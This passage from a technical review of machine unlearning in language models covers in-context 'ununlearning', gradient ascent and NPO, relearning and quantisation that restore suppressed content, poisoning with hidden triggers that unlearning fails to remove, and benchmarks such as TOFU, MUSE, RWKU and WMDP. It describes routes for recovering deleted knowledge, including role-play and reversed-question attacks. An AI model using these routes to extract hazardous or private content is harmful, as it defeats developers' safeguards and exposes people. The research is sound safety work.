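O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt, a limit that no filter can remove. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues had predicted this a year earlier in *UnUnlearning* (2024). Language models can pick up a new task or concept from the prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called *in-context learning*. *Ununlearning* means using this ability to give a model knowledge that it has unlearned or never had.

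In their example, a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer then removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them for other animals. A user can tell the model that a "tiger" is a big, striped cat and then ask about tigers. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "striped" as well, and the model could no longer reason about zebras.

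Let M be the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and X̂ the inputs that the developer wants it to fail on. Ununlearning succeeds if a user can find a prompt such that

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

The same attack works on a model that never trained on any text about tigers. No unlearning method can remove more than all of that text, so Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to control content must also filter the model's inputs and outputs. They expect these filters to be imperfect too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. Training the model to refuse certain topics is also risky, because a malicious user can infer from a refusal which ideas are worth pursuing.

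How much this matters depends on what the user has to supply. If someone types that Mara Lind was born in Tromsø and the model repeats it, the user learns nothing. If the developer has removed document C and a user pastes it into the prompt, the model adds only the location of a hospital, which the user could find on a map. In the tiger example, the user supplies a one-line definition and the model does all the reasoning. Dangerous knowledge can be similar, because a user may need to give only a short description to get the expertise from the model. Shumailov and colleagues limit their argument to such cases and exclude requests to delete personal data.

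O'Brien and colleagues also tried *circuit breaking*, which trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. This complemented the data filter by giving some protection against harmful information in the prompt. None of their defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text that had been filtered out.

### Has the standard failed?

Critics think a standard of forgetting fails if a model can meet it and still retain the fact. Wei and colleagues count a fact as unlearned only if a strong adversary cannot infer it from the model's remaining knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues doubt that unlearning will work in the long term as the main tool for controlling content, because even perfect unlearning leaves the model able to do what the developer wanted to prevent.

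Yoon and colleagues reply that this is a misunderstanding of the standard's purpose. If the retain set also contains the information, then the retrained model and a correctly unlearned model should both be able to give it, because they learned it from authorised data. A developer may still have good reasons to forbid the answer, but that is a policy about outputs, not unlearning. They also object that removing a fact with all its supports requires deciding which connections count and how far to follow them, and that this cannot be determined from the training data. For example, if a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

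The experiments on deep unlearning support this objection. When a dozen different deletions would hide a fact equally well, a request to remove that fact, unlike a request to delete document A, doesn't specify which deletion is correct.

The reply is weakest in calling the retained data "authorised". The retain set contains whatever nobody has asked the developer to remove, whether or not anyone gave permission to use it. How much this matters depends on the kind of removal request.

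For **privacy**, the remedy depends on what the person objects to. If Mara Lind objects that the developer used a particular page about her without her consent, removing that page answers her complaint. Bogen and colleagues suggest that later inferences about a person may then be acceptable if the data behind them were processed with proper consent. But document C is also about her, and she may never have agreed to its use. If she objects that strangers can learn her birthplace, then on Yoon and colleagues' view she needs control over the model's outputs. That remedy has a legal precedent. In 2019 the European Union's highest court required Google to hide certain results from searches within the EU, without necessarily deleting the underlying data.

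The patient whose health the model infers from similar people is harder to help. Retraining without her records doesn't change the inference, and a deep deletion would have to destroy a general medical pattern, so the critics' standard is too demanding here. She may still have a claim about the inference itself, because California's privacy regulators treat inferred information as personal when a company uses it to build a profile of someone.

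Yoon and colleagues have a strong case on copyright where facts are concerned. Copyright protects a newspaper's wording but not the events it reports. If a model has lost the article but learned about the same events elsewhere, the newspaper has no claim to that knowledge, and deep unlearning would remove information the newspaper doesn't own.

Equivalence to a model retrained without the deleted data doesn't settle whether an output infringes copyright. A drawing of Mickey Mouse can infringe if it is substantially similar to a protected image, even if the model learned the character from photographs taken by visitors to Disney World. Those visitors could license their photographs, but not the character in them. Bogen and colleagues call it tempting but incorrect to argue that the studio's pictures didn't cause the infringement because a model retrained without them would draw him too. They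 point out that other copies of the pictures, or works derived from them, may remain in the training data.

For **safety**, it hardly matters whether the developer had permission to use the data. A school chemistry course is lawful to teach and to train on, yet Bogen and colleagues point out that its contents are enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. The critics are right that deleting a list of dangerous papers may achieve very little. Yoon and colleagues would agree, and would call the aim suppression of a capability. But the filtering experiments show that training without certain data can help suppress a capability when the forget set covers a whole subject. The developer then loses much harmless text, and still needs another safeguard against users who paste the missing knowledge into the prompt.

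## Does a model that stops answering still carry the data's influence?

A model can stop giving an answer while its parameters still carry the effects of the data behind it. A model retrained without that data can also still give the answer. Most unlearning methods for language models change what a model writes, and separate tests are needed to find out whether they also remove the data's effects on its parameters.

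### How one example affects another

Feldman's memorisation score measures how much training on an example helps a model predict that same example. But each example also shifts parameters that the model uses for other inputs. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, extended the score to pairs of examples. As Triantafillou and colleagues write it, the *cross-influence* of example i on example j is

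$$\mathrm{xinf}(A, D, i, j) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] \; - \; \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{i\})}[f(x_j) = y_j]$$

The formula still leaves example i out of the training data, but it tests the model on example j. In the invented case of Mara Lind, removing document A lowers the probability of "Tromsø" from 0.9 to 0.7. Strictly speaking, that drop of 0.2 is cross-influence, because the model is tested on a question about her birthplace rather than on document A.

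Triantafillou and colleagues use the two scores to predict what deleting a forget set should do:

- If both scores are low, the model should stay as it is.
- If the memorisation scores are high and the cross-influence is low, the model should get worse on the forget set and nowhere else. The cat photograph mislabelled "chair" may be such a case.
- If both are high, the model should also get worse on other inputs.

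They leave out examples with low memorisation scores and high cross-influence, but some poisoned data probably belong there, as we will see.

*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) examines how every training text influences a given text, not just how that text influences itself, because near-duplicates can keep a text's self-influence score low.

### Can a developer find a fact and cut it out?

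Training spreads each record's effect over many parameters, so a developer cannot look up a fact and delete it. The closest technique is *model editing*, which changes a trained model so that it outputs a different claim, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. A good edit also works when someone rewords the prompt, and it doesn't change the model's answers about unrelated facts.

A successful edit shows that the chosen parameters can control the answer, but not that the model stored the fact only there or that the edit undid the other effects of the documents the model learned it from. Editing also replaces a fact rather than removing it. If a developer edits a model to answer that Mara Lind was born in Bergen, the result does not match the model retrained without document A, which usually answers Tromsø.

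*Concept erasure* works on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that some of these methods guarantee erasure only against certain predictors, such as linear classifiers. A more complex predictor might still detect the concept. Concepts also overlap, so erasing one can damage others.

### What the common methods change

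Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set, minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives response y to prompt x. The reversal makes training unstable. A language model computes a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities. In ordinary training, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it fades as p approaches 1. In gradient ascent, the push gets stronger as p approaches 0, and the method never settles.

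*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites a proof that gradient ascent makes a language model's weights grow without bound, and an experiment in which a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, reached about 10⁷¹. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a model after gradient ascent what a fictitious author's parents did for a living. The model repeated the word "always" over and over, and received perfect scores for forgetting.

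NPO adds a brake. With π₀ as the model before unlearning, it minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^\beta\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The factor by which NPO multiplies each example's gradient is then

$$w = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

With β = 1, w falls from 1 to about 0.18 once the response is a tenth as likely as before. With β = 0.1, w is still about 0.89 at that point, so NPO behaves much more like gradient ascent. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) reports that NPO unlearns less strongly than gradient ascent but does less damage to the rest of the model. Developers can also limit the damage by training on some of the retain set during unlearning.

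Other methods do not target the probability of a particular response. *Representation scrambling* trains a model so that prompts about the targeted subject produce disordered internal activations. *Refusal training* teaches it to say "I don't know". An output filter leaves the model alone and blocks certain replies. Here is how each might affect a question about Mara Lind's birthplace:

| Method | What it changes | Possible reply |
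|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent or NPO | The probability of the forget set's wording | Another wording, another city or gibberish |
| Representation scrambling | Internal activations on targeted prompts | Vague or meaningless text |
| Model editing | What the model asserts about one fact | "Bergen", if the editor chose it |
| Refusal training | How the model responds to targeted prompts | "I don't know" |
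| Output filter | Nothing inside the model | None, because the filter blocks it |

None of these methods is designed to reach the retrained model's 0.7. They are designed for suppression rather than removal, and Bogen and colleagues think they have more in common with alignment, which trains models to behave as their developers want. Gradient ascent can pass close to the retrained model, as it did in the earlier one-parameter example, but its objective doesn't make it stop there.

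Unlearning methods often suppress recall far below the level of a model that never saw the data. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) measures verbatim recall of the news articles to be unlearned. The original model scored 58.4 and a model retrained without the articles scored 20.8, while gradient ascent and NPO both brought the score down to 0. Both methods also destroyed the model's knowledge of the news it was supposed to keep.

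### The same fact in other words

Even when a method eliminates one response completely, the fact may come back in another. Suppose that, before unlearning, the model says that Mara Lind was "born in Tromsø" with probability 0.6, calls her "a native of Tromsø" with probability 0.3, and gives other answers with probability 0.1. The developer drives the first wording to zero. The remaining probabilities must add up to 1, so if both grow in proportion, "a native of Tromsø" rises to

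$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.1} = 0.75$$

The model still gives her birthplace with probability 0.75, which is higher than the 0.7 for the model retrained without document A. A test that looks for "born in Tromsø" would miss this and count the unlearning as a complete success.

Gradient ascent can make this worse, because it does not share out the freed probability in proportion. If we treat the three replies as single choices with separate scores, each step raises the score of every other reply by an amount proportional to that reply's own probability. The likelier alternative therefore pulls ahead. With a step size of 1, the probabilities change as follows:

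| Steps | "Born in Tromsø" | "A native of Tromsø" | Other answers | Tromsø in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

After four steps, the model has almost stopped producing the targeted wording, but it is more likely to reveal her birthplace than it was before unlearning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the *squeezing effect*, in which gradient ascent takes probability from unlikely alternatives and concentrates it on the most likely one. The effect gets stronger as the targeted response becomes less likely.

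Real models compute the probabilities of all sentences from shared parameters, so lowering the probability of one wording of a fact may also lower the probability of another. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often the fact survives in other words.

Li and colleagues looked for the squeezing effect in a small Llama model trained on questions and answers about fictitious authors. Before unlearning, the model's answer about one author was that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". NPO cut the probability of that answer from 0.98 to 0.06. When the researchers asked again, the model's answer was "She mainly writes in English."

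To see whether this was typical, they sampled many answers from the original model and grouped them by how likely they were. They used a stronger language model to rate how close each sample was in meaning to the deleted answers. The most likely samples were the closest. Replies after NPO were almost as close, and considerably closer than the replies of a retrained model. They also tracked the samples' probabilities during unlearning. Gradient ascent and NPO both made the most likely samples even more likely at first. This effect faded under gradient ascent as the model broke down, but it lasted under NPO.

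The outcome also seems to depend on how the model distributes probability across tokens. *ReLearn* (2025) describes a seesaw effect in models with several likely tokens, where suppressing the most likely token makes the second most likely one take its place. If one token has nearly all the probability, suppressing it spreads that probability over random tokens instead.

Yu and colleagues found that the order of training also affects whether unlearning one reply suppresses a differently worded version of it. For each of 40 prompts, they taught a Llama model a refusal and two differently worded unsafe replies, then used gradient ascent on one of the unsafe wordings. Only that wording became less likely in four of six training orders, while both unsafe wordings became less likely in the other two.

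Triantafillou and colleagues ask whether the shift to paraphrases is a failure of NPO. If the aim is to remove the influence of one specific text, a model that still knows its content from elsewhere may be behaving as it should. For this experiment, the comparison with the retrained model largely answers the question. NPO left the model closer to the deleted answers than retraining did, so it fell short at removing their influence as well as at suppressing them.

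Li and colleagues address this by suppressing the model's own most likely replies along with the original answer. In Mara Lind's case, this would also make "a native of Tromsø" less likely. If it worked perfectly, the model would never name Tromsø, which is what she wants, but it would be further from retraining equivalence.

### What later training brings back

Deleted content can also return after a model has passed its tests. In *benign relearning*, a model produces the deleted content again after further training on harmless data that does not contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier case in which a model had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel. The model reproduced the passage after further training on general descriptions of the characters.

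Cases like this suggested that a shared topic brings the content back. An earlier benchmark seemed to confirm it, mostly because its on-topic datasets were larger, so the models that used them received more training. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues gave every dataset the same amount of training, the on-topic datasets lost most of their advantage. For Harry Potter trivia, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

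They then tested another explanation, that sentence structure matters more than topic. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters had learned about 200 fictitious authors and then unlearned ten of them. The researchers checked whether it could still give those ten authors' full names, and compared two kinds of further training data:

- other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born;
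- questions asking for the full names of different authors.

To measure how alike two sentences are in form, they used

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into the other, and |s| is the length of string s. By this measure, "born in Tromsø" is closer to "born in Bergen" (0.57) than to "a native of Tromsø" (0.44). The questions about different authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the deleted ones, against 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors.

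Training on the similarly worded questions consistently brought back more of the deleted names than training on the other dataset, even though that dataset was about the right authors and contained their names. This held for all three unlearning methods. After one run of gradient ascent, training on the other dataset recovered no names however long it continued, while the similarly worded questions brought names back after a few updates. SCRUB, which had suppressed the names fastest, was especially vulnerable.

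Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that, in the unlearned model, the similarly worded questions produced gradients much like those of the deleted ones, so training on either pushed the parameters in much the same direction. This suggests that the methods had partly suppressed a way of answering, while the names remained in the model. When the researchers reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the model recovered less of the deleted information afterwards. Unlearning was also faster and did less damage to the rest of the model.

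Compression can bring content back without any new data. Developers often compress a model by *quantising* it, which means storing each parameter with fewer digits to save memory. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which this revealed information that a model had supposedly forgotten. Rounding is a plausible explanation. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.401 to 0.398 and compression then rounds to two decimal places, both values become 0.40 and the change is lost.

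Recovery is evidence of leftover influence only if a retrained model would not show it under the same treatment. If Mara Lind's developer suppresses "Tromsø" and further training brings its probability back to 0.7, the model only matches the retrained model. If the probability returned to 0.9 while the retrained model stayed at 0.7 after the same training, that would suggest document A's influence had survived. The fictitious authors provide a clearer test, because a model that had never learned an invented name would be very unlikely to produce it in full.

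### Influence that is not an answer

Deleted data can leave a model with a skill or a habit, as well as with something it could write down. Yoon and colleagues call such a skill or habit a *derived capability*, meaning behaviour that the model plausibly learned from the forget set but shows on inputs outside it.

Their main example is a model trained without permission on another company's reasoning traces, which are solutions to mathematical problems worked out by a stronger model. Some providers forbid using their models' output to train competitors, so the company might demand that the developer unlearn the traces. Suppose the developer's model solves 70 per cent of new problems but would solve only 50 per cent if retrained without the traces. The developer trains it to refuse every problem in the traces. It now fails all of those problems, as a simple forgetting test requires, but it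 still solves 70 per cent of new ones, so it keeps all the ability it gained from the traces.

By the standard of retraining equivalence, the model should drop to about 50 per cent. Developers would normally count this drop as damage, and many unlearning methods are designed to avoid it. Yoon and colleagues accept that the implication is uncomfortable, but say that a method that preserves a skill the model gained from the forget set is not unlearning. Examining the traces one by one would not reveal this dependence, since each trace probably has very little cross-influence on a new problem, even if thousands together have a lot.

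Data poisoning is a sharper test, because the attacker intends the data to change the model's behaviour on other inputs. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained image classifiers and language models on partly poisoned data. They gave eight unlearning methods the complete list of poisoned examples as the forget set. Some attacks lowered a model's overall accuracy, some caused errors on particular inputs, and some planted a hidden trigger, such as a word that changes how the model classifies any text containing it.

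The poisoned images kept their correct labels and differed only slightly from the originals. A model would probably classify most of them correctly without training on them, so their memorisation scores may be low even though together they cause errors elsewhere. Triantafillou and colleagues' list does not include this combination, and a developer who checks only how the model handles the forget set could easily overlook it.

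Pawelczyk and colleagues also designed a poison that does no noticeable harm but is easy to measure. They add random noise ξ to some training examples and keep a record of it. After training, they compute how the model's error on each clean original changes with small changes to the input. This gives a gradient g, which they compare with the noise:

$$I = \frac{g \cdot \xi}{\sigma \lVert g \rVert}$$

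Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model never trained on the noise, I follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the model did train on it, the mean is above 0, and perfect unlearning would bring it back to 0. If the mean is 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags about 9 per cent of the noise used in training and 1 per cent of fresh noise. The test needs one training run, whereas the strongest membership inference attacks need hundreds.

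None of the eight methods could undo every type of attack, even with a fairly large compute budget. Which method worked best depended on the attack and the task, and Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that the methods currently offer limited benefit over retraining. For image classifiers, *MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied widely with the type of attack. One method failed to preserve the model's accuracy when the number of poisoned images to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

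Most of these attacks are designed to have large effects from few examples, so ordinary documents may have less influence after unlearning. But the methods also failed to remove the traces of the random noise, which was not designed to change the model's behaviour. The experiments also made removal easier, because the developer knew every poisoned example. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work in which methods built to remove known examples failed catastrophically when the developer had found only some of the corrupted data.

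### Is it enough not to answer?

Yoon and colleagues think that reliably withholding deleted content from users is a valuable goal and often a sufficient one, but that it falls short when someone needs the data's influence gone or needs the forgetting to survive later changes to the model. Many people would say that withholding is always enough, because the danger in a leaked address or a copied article is exposure.

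Whether suppression is enough for Mara Lind depends largely on who holds the parameters. If a company runs the model on its own servers, outsiders cannot retrain or compress it, and a good filter may give her all she wants. But if anyone can download the model, they can run it without the filter, and ordinary fine-tuning might accidentally undo the suppression.

Suppression can also require a developer to keep the information that someone wants gone. Bogen and colleagues note that a filter for images of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so someone probably trained it on pictures of him. Similarly, a filter that hides Mara Lind's birthplace may need to store her name and "Tromsø". She might accept that, but keeping her data is a questionable way to comply with a request to erase it. Bogen and colleagues think suppression would probably not be enough if a law explicitly required developers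 to remove training data.

Refusing to answer is least adequate as unlearning when the model has derived a capability from the data. A company whose reasoning traces were taken to train a model gains little if the model refuses to repeat them but keeps the skill it learned from them. With poisoned data, there may be no secret to withhold, because the harm is that the model gives wrong answers to ordinary questions.

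## What do the main benchmarks count as forgetting?

Researchers compare unlearning methods on benchmarks, which are shared datasets with fixed scoring rules. Yoon and colleagues report that unlearning in a language model is usually counted as successful when the model fails to correctly answer questions about the deleted material. This tests for suppression, although many researchers who use it say their goal is removal.

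### The Harry Potter experiment

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make Meta's language model Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter novels, so that it would behave like a model trained on everything except the books. Their method took about one GPU-hour, compared with over 184,000 for the original training.

For each token in the books, they needed a plausible alternative from a model that had never trained on them. They first trained the model further on the novels. Tokens whose scores rose in this *reinforced* model were probably tied to the books, so they lowered those scores:

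$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{base}} - \alpha \max(0,\; v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{base}})$$

with α = 5. Suppose that after "Harry went to find", the token "Ron" has a score of 10 in the original model and 12 in the reinforced one, while "his" has 7 in both. "Ron" drops to 10 − 5 × 2 = 0, and "his" becomes the likeliest continuation. They also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions from the books with neutral substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts", and recorded what the model predicted for the altered text. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model to make these neutral predictions in response to the real text.

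Eldan and Russinovich tested the unlearned model on 300 prompts written with GPT-4's help and scored its completions for familiarity with the Harry Potter books. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, with only small losses on general benchmarks. The model described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" and said his best friends were "a talking cat and a dragon". They reported some leaks, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools, and published the model so that others could look for more.

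*Who's Harry Potter?* doesn't compare its unlearned model with one retrained without the novels. A retrained model would still have been trained on reviews, film pages and fan sites, so it probably wouldn't describe Harry Potter as an actor, as the unlearned model did. A low familiarity score therefore doesn't show that the unlearned model behaves like a retrained one.

Others soon found that the model could still produce much of the information. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that it readily explained who Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Snape were when asked in Russian. The subtitle of *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) describes removal as "harder than reported". *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tried the same task with only a prompt and a filter. When asked about Hermione's time-travel device, Llama 2 replied that it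 had "never heard of such a thing, Hermione" and added a wink, a reply the paper lists among its examples of correct unlearning.

### TOFU and its invented authors

A benchmark with a trustworthy reference needs facts that a model can learn from only one place. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to generate 200 fictional authors and 20 question-answer pairs about each. A model is fine-tuned on all 4,000 pairs, and unlearning methods are then used to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The reference is a retrained model, which is the same base model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors.

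The reference is clean because no other text mentions these people, so leaving out an author's 20 pairs removes everything the model could have learned about that author. This isn't true of real collections of text, where removing document A about Mara Lind still leaves documents B, C and D, and possibly others that nobody has found.

Even invented facts can sometimes be guessed. In GPT-4's first attempt, most of the fictional authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and most of their book titles contained words like "echoes" and "shadows". Maini and colleagues therefore chose each fictional author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and gave GPT-4 varied words to use in the titles.

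Their main measure starts with the *truth ratio*, which compares how probable a model finds wrong and right answers to a question q:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here ã is a paraphrase of the right answer, 𝒜 is a set of five wrong answers in the same form, and the exponents correct for length. The ratio uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording. For a question about the genre of an author named Carmen Montenegro, the right answer is historical fiction and a wrong one is romance. If a model gives the right answer a length-corrected probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones an average of 0.15, the ratio is 0.25. A model that never trained on her might give 0.30 and 0.27, for a ratio of 0.9.

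TOFU computes this ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two collections of ratios. Its statistic D is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, which give the share of ratios at or below each value. The *forget quality*, for which higher is better, is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution.

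None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried on Llama 2 7B reached a forget quality above 0.01 when removing two authors. Some reached a high forget quality when removing more authors, but by then the models were unusable.

A high p-value shows only that the test found no difference, and a small test finds few. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximation for n questions:

$$p \approx 2\exp(-n D^2)$$

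With a gap of D = 0.2, removing two authors (40 questions) gives a p-value of about 0.4, which passes easily. With the same gap, removing twenty authors (400 questions) gives a p-value of about 0.0000002. Forget quality therefore can't be compared between forget sets of different sizes.

*TULIP* (2026) still applies the test to TOFU and to PISTOL, a benchmark in which the model has to forget 20 question-and-answer pairs about a sales contract between two companies. But according to Yoon and colleagues, several other papers use TOFU's data without the retrained model and check only whether the answers have disappeared.

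A common tool for such checks is ROUGE-L. Its recall version measures the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. If the reference is "Mara Lind was born in Tromsø", the reply "Mara Lind was born in Bergen" scores 5/6, or 0.83, and the reply "Tromsø" scores 0.17. The second reply reveals her birthplace, but its lower score makes it look like better forgetting. Llama 2 7B scored 0.36 on questions about TOFU's fictional authors before it was trained on them, so a score near 0 after unlearning doesn't show that the model has returned to its earlier state.

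### MUSE and its six criteria

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used two forget sets of real text. One consists of BBC news articles published after Llama 2's release. The other consists of the Harry Potter novels, and for this set they used a model that had not trained on the books. In both cases they fine-tuned the model on the forget and retain sets together, and trained a reference model on the retain set alone.

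MUSE judges unlearning by six criteria. Three reflect what the data's owner wants, which is that the model should not continue passages word for word, answer questions about them, or reveal that it trained on them. The other three reflect what the developer wants, which is for the model to keep its other knowledge and to handle both large removal requests and successive ones.

The measure of *privacy leakage* uses membership inference:

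$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

The AUC here measures how well an attack separates the forget set from unseen articles. For the news articles, it was 0.47 with the retrained model, which is close to chance. With the original model it was almost 0, meaning that the attack separated the two groups almost perfectly but in reverse order, so the leakage score is about −100 per cent. A method that makes the deleted articles abnormally improbable gets a large positive score. The target is a leakage score of 0, which means that the AUC matches the retrained model's.

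These are some of the results for news, with every score on a scale of 0 to 100 except leakage, which is a percentage:

| Model | Verbatim recall | Answers about deleted articles | Privacy leakage | Answers about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 24.4 | 0 |
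| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |

Lee and colleagues write that an unlearned model should match the retrained one on any measure. But for recall and answers, they count any score below the retrained model's as success, and they describe methods that reach 0 as performing exceptionally well. Gradient ascent has the best scores in all three of the data owner's columns because it has wrecked the model, which only the last column shows.

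MUSE also tested a simplified version of Eldan and Russinovich's method on the novels. Verbatim recall fell from 99.8 to 18.0, close to the retrained model's 14.3, but the question-answering score fell only from 59.4 to 55.7, while the retrained model scored 28.9. This test is a little unfair to the original experiment because the simplified version leaves out the neutral substitutes, and Eldan and Russinovich had found that the method hardly worked without them.

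On the measures that matter to developers, the models lost more of their other knowledge as the forget set grew from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and with each of four successive unlearning requests.

### RWKU and WMDP, which have no retrained model

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests the removal of knowledge that models already have. Jin and colleagues picked 200 famous people, including Stephen King, by the number of visits to their Wikipedia pages. A developer gets only a name and a model, with no forget set, because Jin and colleagues think it is very hard to find every text behind a piece of knowledge. Instead, they have the model write about the person, and they run unlearning methods on what it writes.

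The model then answers 13,131 questions about the target. Over half are attacks, such as prompts that tell the model to play a role or that reverse the question. Another 11,379 questions test whether it can still answer correctly about related people and things. For questions about the target, a lower ROUGE-L score is better, regardless of what a retrained model would have scored. RWKU also uses membership inference, but it treats a much higher loss on text about the target than on other text as better, with no upper limit. A loss that MUSE would penalise as abnormal can therefore improve a method's result on RWKU.

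Fill-in-the-blank questions and attacks often drew out facts that the model did not give when asked directly. One of the better methods was a prompt telling the model to behave as if it had forgotten, which left its parameters unchanged.

Defining what a model should forget is harder when the person is famous. Maini and colleagues ask what it would mean to forget a former president or a pop star, and expect people to use the right to be forgotten mainly for documents that are rare in the training data. Jin and colleagues chose celebrities because a benchmark for many models needs facts that all of them have learned.

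The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests a model's hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, spent over $200,000 on multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The conference version has 3,668 questions, and another version has 4,157. They cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, but leave out the dangerous details because publishing those would help attackers. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets 25 per cent right. The aim is to lower a model's score to about that level without hurting its general knowledge.

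Li, Pan and colleagues supply biology papers and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub as material for unlearning, which are samples of a subject rather than a list of what the model trained on. Their method changes the model's internal activations on such text. It cut the accuracy of Zephyr 7B, an openly available model, from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent in biology and from 42.9 to 24.9 per cent in cybersecurity, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. But the model also became much worse at introductory virology and computer security.

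Nobody knows what a retrained model would score on these questions, because nobody has specified which data to leave out of its training. If only the supplied papers were left out, the model might score nearly as well as before. Accuracy on these questions is still a standard measure of forgetting, used for example in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Main measure of forgetting | Role of a retrained model |
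|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors | Test on truth ratios | The target |
| MUSE | News articles or novels | Recall, answers and privacy leakage | The target for leakage, an upper limit for the rest |
| RWKU | Facts about famous people | Overlap with the right answers | None |
| WMDP | Hazardous subjects | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |

### How a silent model comes first

Suppose we compare how well four models have forgotten document A, which is about Mara Lind. A model retrained without the document still answers "Tromsø" with probability 0.7, so 0.7 is the reference.

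| Model | Probability of "Tromsø" | Distance from the reference | Rank if lower is better | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never says "Tromsø" | 0 | 0.70 | 1 | 4 |
| After strong gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.68 | 2 | 3 |
| Retrained without A | 0.7 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Untouched | 0.9 | 0.20 | 4 | 2 |

A metric that rewards low accuracy ranks the silent model first and the retrained model third, even though the retrained model defines success. When models are ranked by distance from the retrained model, the silent model comes last, behind even the untouched model. The untouched model is 0.2 away, so a method has to end up closer than that to improve on doing nothing.

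The two rankings agree when the retrained model scores close to zero. If the request covers all four documents, the reference score is 0.02, so the silent model is 0.02 away from it and the untouched model is 0.88 away. TOFU is designed to create this situation, so a low score is stronger evidence of forgetting there than on RWKU, where the facts about a celebrity appear in many places on the web.

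### When the score depends on one answer

A retrained model is not much help if the comparison covers too little of what the models can write. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove two of TOFU's authors from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Forget quality, which they report as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value (0 is best), improved from −20.73 to −5.03. But the model still gave the original answer word for word when asked what one deleted author's parents did for a living.

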